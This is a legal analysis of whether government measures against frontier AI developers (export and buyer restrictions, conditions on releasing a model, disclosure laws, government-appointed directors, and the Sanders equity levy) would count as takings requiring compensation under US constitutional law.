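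Marien's article on banning foreign apps treats national security and the old rules about contraband as part of the expectations factor, rather than as separate exemptions. A court would ask whether the government had pursued the same aim before, and whether the company could have expected the means the government used. Congress has long restricted imports and foreign trade for security reasons, so Marien concludes that a foreign app company should expect even a complete ban. On this view, expectations should prevail when the factors are evenly balanced, so the government owes no compensation even though the American business loses all its value.

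This is more careful than a blanket exemption, since a company could still win if the measure was really unexpected. Marien would also make officials name the specific danger and explain how the measure addresses it, so that they could not use security as a pretext. That safeguard is attractive, but the second requirement is hard to reconcile with *Lingle* because it invites a court to ask whether the measure works.

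The argument applies only partly to an American developer. Marien thinks that domestic companies doing business abroad should expect serious regulation too, which would weaken a claim for lost foreign customers. But an approved-buyer list that also excludes Americans is very different from an import ban. Unlike ByteDance, the example company might also have neither the text of a statute nor the option of selling to an acceptable owner.

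### Signed contracts with excluded customers

If the company has already signed contracts with customers who are not on the list, it could try to avoid the three-factor test by arguing that the government destroyed those contracts outright. The Federal Circuit made this argument difficult in *King v. United States* (2025), a case about a law that let a pension plan cut benefits it owed. The judges accepted that the government takes intangible property when it seizes the property for itself or transfers it to someone else, but they applied the three-factor test where the government had only ended the right.

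*Brief of Prof. Richard A. Epstein and the Manhattan Institute* urged the Supreme Court in February 2026 to hear the pensioners' case. It argued that the three-factor test suits land-use disputes but makes no sense for financial contracts. It doesn't matter to an owner whether the government seizes a boat, gives it to a ferry company or sinks it. Epstein would still let the government outlaw a product without paying for every contract that fails as a result, but he would require payment when officials know about a particular contract and deliberately destroy it.

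By that standard, a general list of approved buyers would not be an automatic taking, but an order to end the company's contract with a named bank might be. *Omnia* makes the distinction weaker than the brief suggests. Epstein describes the government in that case as merely frustrating a contract, but it had specifically told the steelmaker not to perform it.

*Per Se Non-Takings* calls it entirely plausible that the present Supreme Court will abandon the three-factor test, as it has abandoned other landmark decisions of the same period. Developers would not necessarily gain from this. A restriction on customers might become compensable if the Court adopted per se rules more generous to owners, but the example company would have no claim for its $96 billion if the Court required payment only for physical takings and total losses.

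### When a claim would be strong

Under present law, a combination of facts that few owners have would help the company's takings claim. Suppose it trained its newest model in 2025, after officials had told it in writing that domestic sales needed no approval, and the model had its own licence and customers. A year later, the government restricted sales to a handful of federal contractors, leaving the model with a tenth of its value for the rest of its commercial life. Rivals kept selling equally capable models to everyone, and officials refused to explain how to get another buyer approved. A court that found a taking on those facts would extend existing cases only modestly.

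Even then, the government might win by proving a serious danger specific to that model. The claim also weakens quickly if the facts change slightly. If the company had trained the model in September 2026, it would have known what Commerce had done in June. If its rivals faced the same list, the company could not argue that it had been singled out. Under the original list, the model would lose 60% of its value, which is less than the loss in any of the successful cases above.

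Most claimants lose because they have to prove their case on all three factors, and a strong showing on one seldom makes up for a weak showing on another. CCA, for example, won on the character of the government's action but lost the case. The government can usually rebut a claim on at least one factor, because restrictions usually leave some profitable use and owners usually had some warning.

The litigation is also slow. Rose Acre sued in 1992, and the Federal Circuit did not reject its claim until 2009. CCA's case began in 1997 and ended in 2011. In that time, the example company's customers would have replaced its newest model more than a dozen times, so most developers will gain more from arguing with officials about who belongs on the list than from suing.

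## Control imposed as a condition of releasing a model

The government can sometimes get property without paying for it by requiring it as a condition of a permit. An outright order to admit federal inspectors to the example company's data centre would probably be a taking. But if the government could lawfully stop the company from releasing its newest model, it might offer to approve the release in return for the same access, without owing compensation. The company could refuse the offer and not release the model.

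Making control a condition of release works only if the government has the power to refuse permission and a refusal would not itself be a taking. Developers will usually struggle to show that a bar on release is a taking, which gives the government bargaining power.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company has to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States, and the application must include test results. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it to assess applications from competitors, which saved those companies the cost of repeating the tests.

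In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about how the agency could use or disclose safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Possibly |
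| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data and use it for competitors on stated terms | No |

Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the newest data to get the registrations. Justice Blackmun wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The government can easily meet that standard. Monsanto objected that the law made it give up property to get a licence. Blackmun replied that Congress could restrict pesticide sales anyway, and that Monsanto could protect its secrets by selling only abroad. A frontier developer might not have that option, since export controls can close foreign markets.

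For the middle period, Monsanto could reasonably rely on the promise of secrecy, so publishing or using its trade secrets from those years would be a taking if Monsanto had marked them as secret, Missouri law protected them, and arbitration with competitors did not fully compensate the company. The promise had to be in force on the day Monsanto submitted the data. In 1975 Congress extended the protection to data submitted since January 1970, but Monsanto could not have relied on that extension when it submitted the earlier data.

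Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. A criminal statute already barred officials from disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, and the government had a policy of keeping pesticide data confidential. She saw no reason why the 1972 law, which had weaker penalties, should create a stronger expectation of confidentiality. Her objection is convincing, but under the majority's rule a developer should not rely on anything less than an express promise.

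The EPA also argued that federal law overrode Monsanto's property rights under state law. The Court answered that accepting this argument would leave the Takings Clause with nothing to protect. By the same reasoning, Congress could not avoid paying for secret model weights just by declaring that they were no longer property.

However, a company has no takings claim for sales it loses because disclosed data show its product is harmful. If federal testers published evidence that the example company's model could help someone make a pathogen, and customers left, the company could not recover the lost sales as the value of a trade secret.

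### Whether permission to sell is a benefit

In *Horne*, the government relied on *Monsanto* to defend the raisin reserve. It argued that growers voluntarily gave up part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest, and that those who disliked the bargain could plant something else or sell their grapes for wine. In one of the years at issue, growers had to give up 47% of their raisins.

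Chief Justice Roberts rejected the argument, and Scalia and six other justices joined this part of his opinion. Roberts held that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the owner gives up the right to compensation. He contrasted this with a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes his remark that raisins are not dangerous pesticides.

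Developers and the government will therefore argue over whether a frontier model is more like a raisin or a pesticide. The comparison with pesticides is much stronger if tests have shown that the model is dangerous than if officials are acting only as a precaution. The federal government had regulated pesticides for nearly 75 years when the Court decided *Monsanto*, but frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation.

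### Connection and proportion

The Supreme Court applies a stricter test to conditions on building permits. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the government's reason for restricting the project, and a "rough proportionality" to the project's effects. Hodges and La Fetra (2025) trace the test through four cases in their paper *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*. Both work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, whose lawyers represented the owners in the last two cases.

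In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency would let a family rebuild its beach house only if the public could cross the family's beach. The agency said the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court struck down the condition for lack of a connection to that problem, because it could not understand how letting people walk along the beach would help people on the road see the ocean.

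*Dolan* (1994) added the requirement that a permit condition be proportionate to the project's effects. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge a plumbing and electrical supply store, and the city of Tigard demanded about a tenth of her land for a stream buffer and a bicycle path. The city's concerns about stormwater and traffic were legitimate, but general studies of the benefits did not show that its demand matched the effects of this particular expansion.

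In *Koontz* (2013), the Court extended the test to demands for money. Coy Koontz wanted to develop 3.7 acres in Florida. A water district told him to either shrink the project and give up rights over the other 13.9 acres, or pay for work on the district's land several miles away. The Court held that the district had to show connection and proportion even if it asked for money instead of land.

George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The California courts did not apply the *Nollan*/*Dolan* test, which requires a permit condition to be connected and roughly proportional to the project's effects, because elected officials had set the fee for a whole class of owners. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that legislatures are not exempt from the test. As an example of a condition with no such connection,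 Justice Barrett imagined a planning commission that grants a building permit only if it can hold its annual holiday party in the owner's backyard.

The Court left open whether a condition imposed on a whole class of properties must be tailored as specifically as one imposed on a single project. The question matters for AI because Congress would probably set standard conditions for all frontier models. Hodges and La Fetra point out that Sheetz's house incurred the same fee as a 34,441-square-foot church. The developer of a specialised drug-design model could similarly object to tests meant for general-purpose models.

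### Safety inspections

In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court used this test to keep ordinary inspections outside its rule on physical entry. Roberts wrote that if the government grants a permit, licence or registration on condition that it can carry out reasonable health and safety inspections, the condition should easily meet the requirements of connection and proportion. He cited inspections involving pesticides, hydroelectric projects, pharmaceuticals and nuclear material. The union organisers' visits did not qualify because they were unrelated to any benefit the growers received or any danger the growers posed to the public.

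### Beyond building permits

Roberts's examples, which include the registration of a drug factory, suggest that the two-part test applies beyond land use. The principle behind the test began with business licences. Hodges and La Fetra describe a 1926 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a trucking company to devote its property to public use before it could use the highways.

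Some evidence also supports a narrower reading. The Court has called the test a "special application" of that older principle to land-use permits, and in *Koontz* it relied on the direct link between the demand and a particular piece of land. In *Sheetz*, it also referred to land-use permits.

No court appears to have decided which standard applies to conditions on releasing an AI model. A judge would probably apply the two-part test to demands for access to buildings and the looser *Monsanto* standard to demands for information. That would help the government, because model weights are information.

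Another difficulty for the government is that no statute clearly requires a permit to release a model. The executive order of June 2, 2026, provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release but disclaims any licensing requirement. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers will feel they have to take part anyway. The benchmark that determines which models are covered is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

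But the reasoning in the permit cases depends on the government's lawful power to refuse a permit. If it had no such power over a model's release, its approval would give the developer nothing, and a court would have to treat the demand as either a request or an order. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would need to pass legislation before an agency could require approval for model releases.

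Export licences are a partial exception because a statute authorises them. Commerce could try to attach conditions to a licence for foreign users, but it would lose that statutory basis if a court held that remote use is not an export.

### Four conditions on a release

Suppose Congress does pass a law to prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks by requiring federal approval before anyone releases a frontier model. The government might then set any of four conditions for approving the example company's newest model.

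| Condition | Connection to the danger | Proportion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days' access for testing | Close | Good, if officials only test the model | No taking |
| Two inspectors for 90 days | Close, if they check security and safeguards | Probably reasonable | Probably no taking |
| Permanent copy of the weights | Partial | Poor, if a temporary copy would do | Depends on the standard |
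| 100,000 chips for 90 days | Weak | Poor | Probably fails, if remote use counts as a taking |

Testing is the easiest condition to defend. It shows directly whether the model has the abilities that worry Congress, and testers may only need to send it questions. The main burden on the company is delay. If testing delayed the release by 30 days but not the successor, the company would lose about $13 billion, assuming the model's value accrued evenly. The government would not receive that money, though, and a court would probably assess an ordinary wait for approval under the three-factor test.

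The testing condition becomes suspect if officials use the 30 days for their own work. An intelligence agency that runs the model against real targets is getting free use of a product, and that use is little more connected to testing than the holiday party in Barrett's hypothetical was to the building permit. The company should also check what the law allows the government to do with its safety data. Under *Monsanto*, officials could probably use one developer's results to assess a rival's model if the law said so before the developer submitted them.

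Requiring a company to admit the two officials from the earlier example as a condition of release would probably fall within the *Cedar Point* exception if they were checking that nobody could steal the weights and that the safeguards worked. A permanent presence would be harder to justify. The government could say that the danger continues for as long as the model is in use. That is a fair argument for continuing to inspect that model, but it would not justify giving the inspectors access to all the company's unreleased research.

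If the government requires a developer to hand over a model's weights, the outcome could depend on which standard the court applies. Testers can learn things from the weights that they might not learn from the model's answers, for example by removing the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Requiring a temporary copy on a secure machine would probably satisfy both standards if officials deleted the copy after the tests.

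A permanent copy gives the government much more than it needs to decide whether to allow the release. If agencies then use the copy for their own work, they get a product they would otherwise have to buy. That looks disproportionate under *Dolan*, but under *Monsanto* the government might win by announcing the condition in advance and giving a rational reason for it. The company's best reply would come from *Horne*, because a demand for a copy of the product is more like the raisin reserve than a request for safety data. This reply is weaker because the growers gave up physical goods, while the company would still have its model.

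The demand for compute is the hardest to justify. Suppose testing the model takes 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the testing would cost $1.44 million. The government would be demanding 300 times as much.

The government's best argument is that releasing the model creates work for federal cyber defenders, much as a new housing development creates traffic. The defenders need computing power to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This connects the demand for chips to the release, but under *Dolan*, officials would also have to estimate how much of the work this model would cause. A demand for exactly a fifth of the company's chips suggests they had not done so. A seat on the company's board would be at least as hard to connect to the danger of one model.

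The two-part test covers demands that would be takings if the government made them outright. It is unsettled whether remote use of the company's chips is a taking. If it is not, the company may be unable to use the test to challenge a demand for compute.

A developer's remedy for an excessive condition is also uncertain. A condition that fails the two-part test is invalid, but in *Monsanto* the Court set aside an order blocking the EPA because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. The example company might therefore have to accept the condition, release the model and claim payment later. That could be better for the company than holding back a model that is losing value. It should object in writing when it accepts, much as Sheetz paid his fee under protest.

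### Laws that require public disclosure

Public disclosure can destroy a trade secret even if the government keeps nothing for itself. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit decided the Massachusetts tobacco case mentioned earlier, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Musser identifies it as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

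The two judges in the majority found a taking for different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property right, so the total-loss rule applied. The other thought that rule covered only land and applied the three-factor test instead. A developer can cite the result, but the case does not establish which test applies to a secret.

xAI raised both theories against AB 2013, California's law on training data. According to Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, the summary that developers must publish covers the data's sources, how the developer collected and processed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law applies to models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

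California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business there, and that developers are free to stay out. Hattingh notes that this argument is much weaker for models already released, because their developers can no longer opt out. *Horne* is another obstacle, since a court might regard offering a chatbot to the public as ordinary commerce.

So far xAI's main problem has been evidence. When the district court refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, it accepted that xAI had standing to sue but found the takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the court did not rule out the claim succeeding with better evidence. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's objection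 harder to believe.

xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) is a brief supporting California, filed on July 22 with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief from the same day, which argues that the public needs to know more about how these systems work. No decision on the appeal appears to have followed.

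Musser advises lawmakers to draft AI rules with these cases in mind. If a developer must submit secrets to get a licence, the law should not promise to keep them confidential. It should also provide a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, because the Massachusetts law had none. Where possible, lawmakers should set performance standards that require no disclosure. If developers sue anyway, the government may be able to rely on older rules about emergencies and public health.

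The main objection, which Musser acknowledges, is that if the government declines to promise secrecy, it can obtain a valuable secret simply by warning that it may publish what it receives. Some scholars consider it unconstitutional to make a company give up property in exchange for a licence. The Court rejected that argument in *Monsanto*, but *Horne* strengthens it if the licence covers ordinary commerce. A developer that expects officials to publish its data will also submit as little as it can, so the government will learn less about the model.

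The advice about compensation matters less for federal laws, because developers can already sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Under *Monsanto*, an arbitration scheme would mainly require them to arbitrate before suing.

A developer should try to get an express promise of secrecy before it submits anything, which is the opposite of what Musser recommends. It should then mark every document it considers a trade secret. Under *Monsanto*, Congress could repeal the promise later, but the developer could still claim compensation if officials disclosed secrets it had submitted while the promise was in force.

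## Government-appointed directors

The government could appoint directors to an AI developer's board without interfering with its chips, models or customers. It already holds a milder power over U.S. Steel. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that federal approval of Nippon Steel's purchase of the company depended on the government receiving a golden share, a special share that can carry a veto over major decisions. The two companies accepted this condition to complete their deal, but an AI developer might have no choice.

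### What each design takes from shareholders

The directors of an American company choose its chief executive and make its largest decisions, such as whether to sell the business. *A Poor Fit* (2020), an article about employee directors, points out that US law lets only shareholders elect them. How much a government appointee reduces the shareholders' power depends on what the appointee can do.

A government observer attends board meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote. Shareholders still choose every director, but the board can no longer meet in private. It could hardly plan a lawsuit against the Commerce Department with an observer from that department in the room, and a company can lose the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential if an outsider is present when the advice is given.

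Two government directors on a board of nine would lose any vote on which the other seven agreed. But if those seven split four to three, the government directors could give the three a majority by voting with them.

A government-appointed director with a veto could block a board decision without the support of other directors. If the veto covered model releases, the government could keep a model off the market without issuing a ban. But the director couldn't use the veto to make the company release a model or lend anyone its chips.

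With five of nine board seats, the government would choose the chief executive and, through that person, decide what the company trains and who may use it. Shareholders would still elect the other four directors, but the government's five could outvote them on everything.

### Whether the vote is separate property

A share is plainly property, but it is less clear whether the power to elect a board is a separate property right. If it is, shareholders could claim compensation for losing the vote alone.

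Investors value votes separately from the other rights in a share. Some companies issue two classes of share that differ only in their votes, and a bidder usually pays more per share for control of a company than for a small stake. But under *Andrus*, the eagle-feather case, a court weighs the loss of one right against all the rights the owner had in the property. Most shareholders also cannot sell their votes and keep their shares. A court would therefore probably treat the whole share as the unit of property. The exception might be a special class of share that exists only to elect directors, because its holder has almost nothing else to lose.

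State law also limits what shareholders can expect, because states usually reserve a power to change the rules for the companies they charter. New York used this power to raise the number of directors that the city of Rochester, a shareholder, could appoint to a railway's board from four of 13 to seven. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Miller v. State* (1872) because the state had reserved the power before the company existed. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, might rely on the same reasoning. Congress would find that harder because frontier developers don't hold federal charters.

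### A forced seat and a forced entry

Shareholders would compare a government director to the union organisers in *Cedar Point*. They can normally keep anyone they have not elected off the board, and the order would give an outsider a continuing right to attend its meetings, hear the company's secrets and vote. A director would also have more power than the organisers, who could only talk to the workers, because directors help run the company. Under *Loretto*, it would not matter that the government had taken only one seat.

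The government would reply that the shareholders still have their shares, their dividends and their right to sell, and that no director has entered their property, since directors attend meetings by video or in a room that belongs to the company. This reply is strong because the physical-taking rule concerns land and goods. A court would probably accept it if the government had only a board observer, a minority of the directors or a veto.

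When the government seized the mines in *Pewee Coal*, it left the company's managers in place and had them run the mines on its behalf. A majority of five government directors, unlike a minority, could run the example company's data centres in much the same way. The company would then have a serious argument that the government had taken over its physical property, whatever had happened to the shares. The government's best answer is that its directors would have to work for the shareholders.

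### The duty of loyalty

Under Delaware law, a director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, regardless of who appointed them. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that serving on two boards does not dilute the duty owed to either company.

A government-appointed director would owe the company a duty of loyalty, and so would have to stay out of the decision when the company negotiated a price with the Pentagon. The director could not vote to lend an agency 100,000 chips for free as a favour to the government, or give the agency secret training plans without the board's permission. A board observer ordinarily owes no such duty, so an observer could do more damage than a voting director by disclosing secrets, unless the company obtained a confidentiality agreement.

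The duty allows directors some caution about safety. A director could oppose releasing a model if they honestly believed the release would lead to ruinous lawsuits. Anthropic's directors have more latitude than most because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

A government-appointed director owes the company a fiduciary duty, so the government may use the influence it gains only for the company's good. Congress could override that duty by statute, but this would strengthen the shareholders' takings claim because they would have to accept a director who can act against them.

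The director's duty to the company also complicates a claim over a veto. If the government's director blocked the example company's newest model, the government could defend the vote as the business judgment of a director loyal to the company. The company would want the director's emails to see whether an agency had dictated the vote. If one had, the company should challenge the veto as a ban on a $160 billion model, because that is a far larger loss than a board seat.

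### What a 10% fall is worth

The figures below are invented. They show how much of its $400 billion value the example company might lose on the day the government announced each design.

| Design | Fall in value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.5% | $2 billion |
| Two directors of nine | 2% | $8 billion |
| One director with a veto over releases | 10% | $40 billion |
| Five directors of nine | 30% | $120 billion |

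Courts look at the percentage of value lost, and a $40 billion loss that is 10% of the company's value is well below what they have usually required for a taking. The claim would still fail if the property were defined more narrowly. Even if the whole loss came from the newest model, it would be 25% of that model's value, and each share would also fall by only 10%.

If the government appoints a majority of the board, shareholders might also claim the premium that a bidder would have paid for control. If a bidder would have offered 25% above the market price, they would have lost the chance of another $100 billion. But they would need evidence that a bid was likely, and the market price before the order would already have reflected some of that chance.

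The other two factors favour the shareholders. People who bought shares in a developer before 2026 had little reason to expect federal directors, and the order would give the government something for its own use. As in *CCA*, though, that would probably not be enough when the loss is small, so the shareholders would likely lose on the first three designs. They would have a reasonable chance against a government majority, especially if Congress had released the government's directors from the duty of loyalty.

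### Railways and satellites

Congress has put government directors on private boards before. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 created the Union Pacific and let the president appoint two of its 15 directors. An act of 1864 raised the number to five of 20 and put at least one on every standing committee. Government directors could not own the company's stock, and they had to answer the Interior Secretary's questions about its affairs.

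In return, the railway received substantial federal support, including loans and public land, and the 1864 act doubled the land grant. Congress had also reserved the right to amend the charter, so investors had little basis for claiming that the government directors were a surprise. The example company has no federal charter or land grant, so the Union Pacific is a poor precedent for imposing directors on it, though a better one for an agreement in which a developer accepts directors in return for money or federal land.

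The Union Pacific's history suggests that a minority of government directors may achieve little. The railroad's insiders overpaid their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, while government directors sat on the board. One of those directors, the congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares through his son-in-law, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 let the president appoint three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a private company that Congress authorised to build a satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six directors and the other shareholders elected six. Comsat sold its shares in 1964, after Congress had fixed these terms, so every buyer had accepted them. A new AI company that Congress set up on the same basis would have no real takings problem, but this reasoning does not cover an existing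 developer, whose shareholders bought on other terms.

### Banks

Federal regulators have more power over the management of banks than any official has over an AI developer. They can remove a director for serious misconduct, and a troubled bank must notify them before it appoints a new director so that they can object. If a bank is failing, a federal conservator can take over the powers of its directors, officers and shareholders.

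The owner of a failed savings institution argued in *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992) that the government's takeover of the institution was a physical occupation under *Loretto*. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because the institution had chosen to enter a closely regulated business with federally insured deposits, and so had never had the right to keep regulators out.

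The government would have a harder time applying that reasoning to AI developers, which have no deposit insurance and no history of federal supervisors taking over when they get into trouble. Regulators also usually step in because of a problem at a particular bank. If Congress created a licensing system for frontier models that included a power to replace directors, the comparison would be stronger, but only for companies that invested afterwards.

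### Employee directors in Germany

Germany's Codetermination Act of 1976 covers companies with more than 2,000 employees. Employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board (Rasnic 1992, *Germany's Statutory Works Councils and Employee Codetermination*). The board has 12 to 20 members. It appoints and oversees the managers but may not manage the company itself. If a vote ties twice, the chair has a second vote, and the shareholders' side can ensure that the chair is one of its own.

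Companies and employers' associations argued that the law violated their property rights, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it on March 1, 1979. The court accepted that the constitution protects shares as property, but reasoned that shareholders in a large company have only indirect influence over it, and that legislatures may limit property more tightly when it affects many other people's lives. It relied heavily on the chair's second vote, which gave shareholders the final say. It did not decide whether full equality would be constitutional.

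An American court would not have to follow this judgment. The German constitution provides that property carries obligations, and the Takings Clause has no such principle. The company's own workforce, rather than the state, also chose the directors. Still, the judgment is a careful treatment of whether sharing out board seats expropriates shareholders, and its reasoning would help the US government defend appointing a minority of directors, but not a majority, because shareholders would then lose the final say.

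### The dispute over Elizabeth Warren's proposal

Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the *Accountable Capitalism Act* in August 2018. According to OnLabor, a labour-law blog, it would have required corporations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40% of their directors. The directors would have had to consider the interests of everyone with a major stake in the company, including its workers.

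A column in Asharq Al-Awsat quotes one writer who thought such proposals could "save capitalism" and another who called them "the largest seizure of private property in human history". Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the legal case against the bill in FEE's *Elizabeth Warren's Big Power Grab* (2018). He argued that investors had put money into existing companies under different rules, so the new rules would in effect confiscate a large share of the stock's value at once. He conceded that courts have been inconsistent about whether partial losses are takings.

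That concession is a serious problem for his argument. Shareholders would still have elected up to 60% of each board and kept every share. They would have needed to prove a very large fall in value, and a general rule for big companies is the kind of measure that courts tend to uphold under *Penn Central*. The federal charter helps the government less than it might seem to, because Union Pacific's investors could choose whether to join a chartered company, whereas Warren's bill would have required existing companies to get a charter to stay in business.

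Congress never passed Warren's bill, so no court ruled on it. The dispute over it applies only loosely to government-appointed directors, because employees have their own stake in the company's survival and the bill covered every industry. An order putting federal appointees on the boards of three or four AI developers would be easier to attack, because the appointees would lack that stake and the order would single out a few companies.

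### What the Sanders bill would do

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* of June 2026 would go much further by giving the government half of each covered company. The Senate bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

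A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the levy would apply only to the AI part. An AI company could not share a director with any company outside the industry, so many outside directors would probably have to resign from a board. Read literally, the separation rules would also bar firms with other businesses from holding shares in an AI company.

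The company would pay the levy in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half of the 200. The bill requires the same proportion of every class of shares, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes. The bill would also override any company rule that limits new share issues. If the company later gave its employees 10 million shares, it would owe the government another 10 million.

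Suppose the example company has a billion shares worth $400 each. It issues a billion more to the government and receives nothing for them. The company is still worth $400 billion, but each share is worth $200. The existing shareholders have lost $200 billion, and someone who owned 10% of the company now owns 5%.

A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes. The bill instructs the commission to choose representatives and use its shares to elect as many of them as it can. It does not reserve any seats, although Sanders promised "equal representation on each company's board" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

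That could give the commission much more than half the board. In most large American companies, all shareholders vote on every seat, and in a contested election the candidates with the most votes win. If holders of 90% of the private shares all voted against the commission, they would have 900 million votes to its billion, and the commission could win every seat. It would get roughly half only if the company used cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates.

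The bill also removes the limit that the duty of loyalty would impose on the government's representatives. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests" of the company, and nobody could sue them for doing so. American Action Forum reads this protection as also covering other directors who vote with them.

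### Confiscation or tax

Ilya Somin, a law professor, called the plan a confiscation in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, written before the bill's text came out. He argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it is still a taking, just as taking half a house would be. He thinks calling it a "tax" makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take over a house and describe the land-use rights as a tax payment. He also stresses that, unlike a tax on income or even on property, the plan has control of the companies as one of its main purposes. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, adopt his argument.

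The best argument for treating the Sanders bill's levy as a tax starts from the rule, repeated by the Supreme Court in *Koontz*, that taxes are not takings. Suppose Congress instead imposed a one-time cash tax of $200 billion on the example company. The company could pay by selling new shares to private investors, who would then own half the company. The existing shareholders would lose the same $200 billion as under the bill. If the cash tax is constitutional, it is hard to explain why the bill's levy, which costs them no more, should require compensation.

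*Sharing the Algorithm*, the article by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz that inspired the bill, argues that governments have long accepted taxes in forms other than cash. The professors add that the levy covers a class of companies rather than a single company and would fund general public needs, both of which are typical of taxes, and that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them. They see fungibility as the largest obstacle, because courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a specific asset instead of something interchangeable like money. They argue that publicly traded stock is close to cash in many transactions, though no court has tested the point.

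*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, relies mainly on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells, and argues that shares fit the same pattern. However, Maryland would accept the shells' value in money, whereas the Sanders bill offers no cash alternative. The Supreme Court also distinguished *Leonard* in *Horne*, because wild oysters belonged to the state and the packers were paying for the privilege of taking them. Sanders seems to want a similar basis for his bill, which declares AI a "public resource" built on humanity's collective intelligence. But the government does not own the books and code used to train the models, and where training broke the law, the claim belongs to the copyright owners.

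The voting rights are the weakest part of the case for treating the measure as a tax, because a government that only wanted revenue could take cash or non-voting shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote in 2025 that they did not envisage the government receiving a controlling interest, although they later defended the Sanders bill. The argument that new shares merely dilute old ones would also justify taking nearly the whole company. If the government issued itself 99 new shares for every existing one, the shareholders would keep all their shares but own only 1% of the company.

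Somin therefore seems to have the better argument against this bill, but a version with a lower rate, non-voting shares and a cash option would be much easier to defend. A court could still regard even that version as a direct tax on property instead of a tax on doing business. The Constitution would then require Congress to divide the burden among the states by population, which would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few of them.

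The government can avoid most of this by negotiating. The Commerce Department paid $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel, and President Trump has reportedly discussed stakes in AI companies too. A developer that agreed to sell would struggle to show that it was compelled, although Huddleston and DeHaven object that a company that depends on federal contracts and approvals does not bargain freely.

### Why taking shares is the stronger claim

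Adding government directors reduces the value of the shareholders' assets without transferring them. The Sanders levy would transfer half of the company's value to the government, along with half of any dividends and half of the price if someone bought the company. If a court treated the new shares as property the government had taken for itself, the owners would not need the three-factor test, even under *King*, the pension case. If the court applied that test because no existing shares had changed hands, the owners would still start from a 50% loss instead of 10%.

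It can be difficult in practice to determine who should sue. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, claimed that the government had unlawfully diluted its stake. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the claim belonged to AIG. By contrast, shareholders who lost only their right to elect part of a board would probably have their own claim, since a company has no vote in its own elections.

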